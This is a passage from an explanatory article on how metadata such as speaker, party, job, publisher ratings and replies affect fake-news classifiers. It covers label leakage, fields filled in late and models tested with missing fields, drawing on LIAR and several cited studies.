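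Replies offer a faster signal. On X, users can write and rate Community Notes, which appear under misleading posts. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) analysed more than 2.2 million comments and found that users start to fact-check posts in the replies before a note appears. A developer could use these replies as provisional labels. But if the classifier also takes replies as input, its test would partly measure its agreement with those commenters. The cutoff for collecting replies matters too. The 2024 study of moral outrage found that notes change how people reply, so replies posted after a note can leak its verdict.

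### Who fills in each field

Metadata can also arrive late. A field can be complete in a benchmark because an editor filled it in after choosing the statement, or because the compiler collected it years later.

| Field | Who fills it in, and from what | When | How often it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | PolitiFact in LIAR, from the statement's source; the account holder on a platform | After PolitiFact selects the statement; when the account holder signs up | Some LIAR entries have "Facebook posts" instead of a person |
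| Party | PolitiFact, from the speaker's profile | After selection | "None" for 17% of LIAR statements |
| Job | PolitiFact, from the speaker's profile | Possibly after the speaker has changed jobs | LIAR's summary statistics don't count blanks |
| Subject | An editor or compiler, from the finished text | After publication | Never in ISOT; usually missing from a new post |
| Verdict history | A fact-checker, from earlier rulings | After the first ruling | For every speaker whom nobody has checked |
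| Publisher | The web address gives the site; a rating service judges it | Address at once; rating later | No rating for about 98% of records in the study of X described earlier |
| Replies | Other users, in response to the post | Minutes to weeks after posting | For every post at first |

LIAR itself lists "Facebook posts" as a speaker. If all such posts share that name, they also share a verdict history, although different people wrote them. A classifier would then judge a new post by the verdicts on other people's posts.

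The party field has a related problem. *X-CapsNet For Fake News Detection* (2023) reproduces LIAR's counts, which list 2,185 statements with the party "None" and give Facebook posts as an example. "None" can therefore mean that a person has no party or that the party of a post's author is unknown. The job field may not match the job the speaker held when making the statement. Wang describes it as the speaker's current job, but the statements go back to 2007. If PolitiFact updated a profile after an election, a candidate's earlier statement might carry the title of the office the candidate later won.

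Information about publishers can also come from the wrong date. Xiao and Mayer describe papers that combined articles from 2016 and 2017 with technical data about the publishers' websites from around 2019. In the training data of another website classifier, every real news site was still active but only 34 per cent of the misinformation sites were. A classifier could learn to treat a dead website as unreliable, which would not help it judge a new site.

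The information available to a live system depends on who runs it. A platform has an account's age, past posts and replies, but it has a record of the user's party or job only if the user states it. *Combating Fake News* (2019) notes that a new account may have no past behaviour to use.

A browser tool can read the page and look up its address in a list of rated sites. It normally has only the replies shown on the page and little information about the account's activity elsewhere. If the site requires a subscription, the tool may not have the full article. *Is Less Really More?* (2025) tested classifiers with similarly limited information. On two datasets, accuracy was about 10 per cent lower with the title, plus the author where available, than with the full text. The loss is modest, but author names can also identify an outlet.

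A newsroom can learn the most about a claim, because a reporter can look up the speaker's office, search past rulings and call the source. But this takes time, so reporters can do it for only a few claims. Fields like LIAR's therefore suit a tool for fact-checkers better than a filter that must handle every post.

### When a field disappears

Most studies of metadata train a separate model for each combination of fields, as Long and colleagues did with LIAR. This shows how much a field helps, but not how a trained model behaves when a field it was trained on is missing. Few experiments on fake news test that directly.

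In one exception, *Collaboration and Controversy Among Experts*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained rumour classifiers with either 16 or two replies per post and tested both versions with two. The table gives the average accuracy of the five existing models in their comparison.

| Dataset | Trained with 16 replies, tested with two | Trained and tested with two |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 75.8% | 76.4% |
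| Twitter16 | 74.0% | 74.9% |
| Weibo16 | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| Weibo20 | 86.0% | 85.8% |

Wang and colleagues argue that the mismatch between training and testing harms performance, but in these figures it lowers scores by less than a point on the Twitter datasets and not at all on Weibo. They had a language model write the missing replies, which raised scores by an average of 2.6 points across models and metrics when there were too few real replies at test time. The generated replies may help a classifier use the post and the language model's general knowledge, but they can't include what witnesses have seen since the post appeared.

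Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Realible Multimodal Misinformation Recognition with Incomplete Modality*, tested detectors on posts with parts removed. With three-quarters of the words and a quarter of the image missing, the accuracy of an earlier detector called NSLM fell from 92.3 to 71.7 per cent on Weibo, while their own model fell only from 95.2 to 92.6. But the training posts had the same gaps as the test posts, so the result shows how well a model can adapt to gaps its developer expected and is little evidence of how it would handle unexpected ones.

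The clearest experiment on metadata comes from medicine. *Masked Privileged-Information Distillation for Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification Under Missing Clinical Metadata* (Barua, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to distinguish six skin conditions from a photograph and 21 fields about the patient. In one version of training, the researchers hid a random selection of fields each time, from none to all of them. Some models also learned from the predictions of a larger model, called a teacher, that always had every field. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average recall over the six conditions.

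| Training | All fields at test time | No fields at test time |
|---|---|---|
| All fields, with teacher | 80.1% | 43.5% |
| Fields hidden at random, with teacher | 78.4% | 70.6% |
| All fields, no teacher | 77.1% | 48.7% |
| Fields hidden at random, no teacher | 73.3% | 67.5% |

When the metadata were missing, the model with a teacher lost 36.6 points if it had been trained without hidden fields, but only 7.8 if fields had been hidden during training. Hiding fields in training lowered its score by 1.7 points when all the metadata were present. A separate model that used only the photograph scored 67.3 per cent, so switching to it when the metadata were missing would also have avoided most of the loss. That model had a larger image network, which gives it a slight advantage in this comparison.

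Missing metadata do not always cause this much damage. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained language models on artificial text with and without metadata. The two kinds of model predicted the next token about equally well when the metadata were absent at test time, and training with metadata helped only when they were present.

These results suggest four options for a fake-news classifier. The simplest is to train without fields that may be missing, as Pelrine and colleagues did with LIAR. This may barely reduce performance when the field adds little to the text. In *Evaluating Software User Feedback Classifiers on Unseen Apps, Datasets, and Metadata* (2021), metadata did not significantly improve modern language models that sorted software reviews, perhaps because the models could infer much of the same information from the wording.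 Leaving out a field reduces performance more when it has information that the text lacks, such as a properly dated verdict history.

Hiding metadata fields at random during training keeps their benefit when they are available. For models of historical newspapers, *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better* (2022) found that hiding the metadata 25 per cent of the time generally worked best, though its evidence that metadata improved classification was mixed. In news, fields are also often blank for a reason. If most posts without a named speaker in the training data are false, a classifier may learn that a blank means "fake" and flag accurate posts when a technical fault removes the speaker's name. Hiding names at random from both true and false posts would weaken that association, but it would not fix a field that leaks the label, because the classifier could still use the leak whenever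 the field was present.

The third option is to infer the field from the text. *Multi-aspect Multilingual and Cross-lingual Parliamentary Speech Analysis* (2022) trained BERT to predict politicians' age group, gender and political wing from their speeches. But if *g*(*x*) is a field inferred only from text *x*, it can't add information about the label *y*:

*I*(*y*; *x*, *g*(*x*)) = *I*(*y*; *x*)

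Inferring a missing field can help if the program that infers it learned something useful from other data, but the classifier may then treat people as members of a party because they sound like members. Xiao and Mayer warn that judging users' credibility from inferred demographic traits can reinforce existing biases.

The last option is to keep a second, text-only classifier for items with missing fields. Each classifier needs its own threshold, and the developer should average their test scores, weighted by how often each will run. Suppose the full classifier is right 80 per cent of the time and the text-only one 60 per cent. If only a fifth of live posts have all the fields, the system's accuracy is 64 per cent, compared with 80 per cent on a benchmark with complete records.
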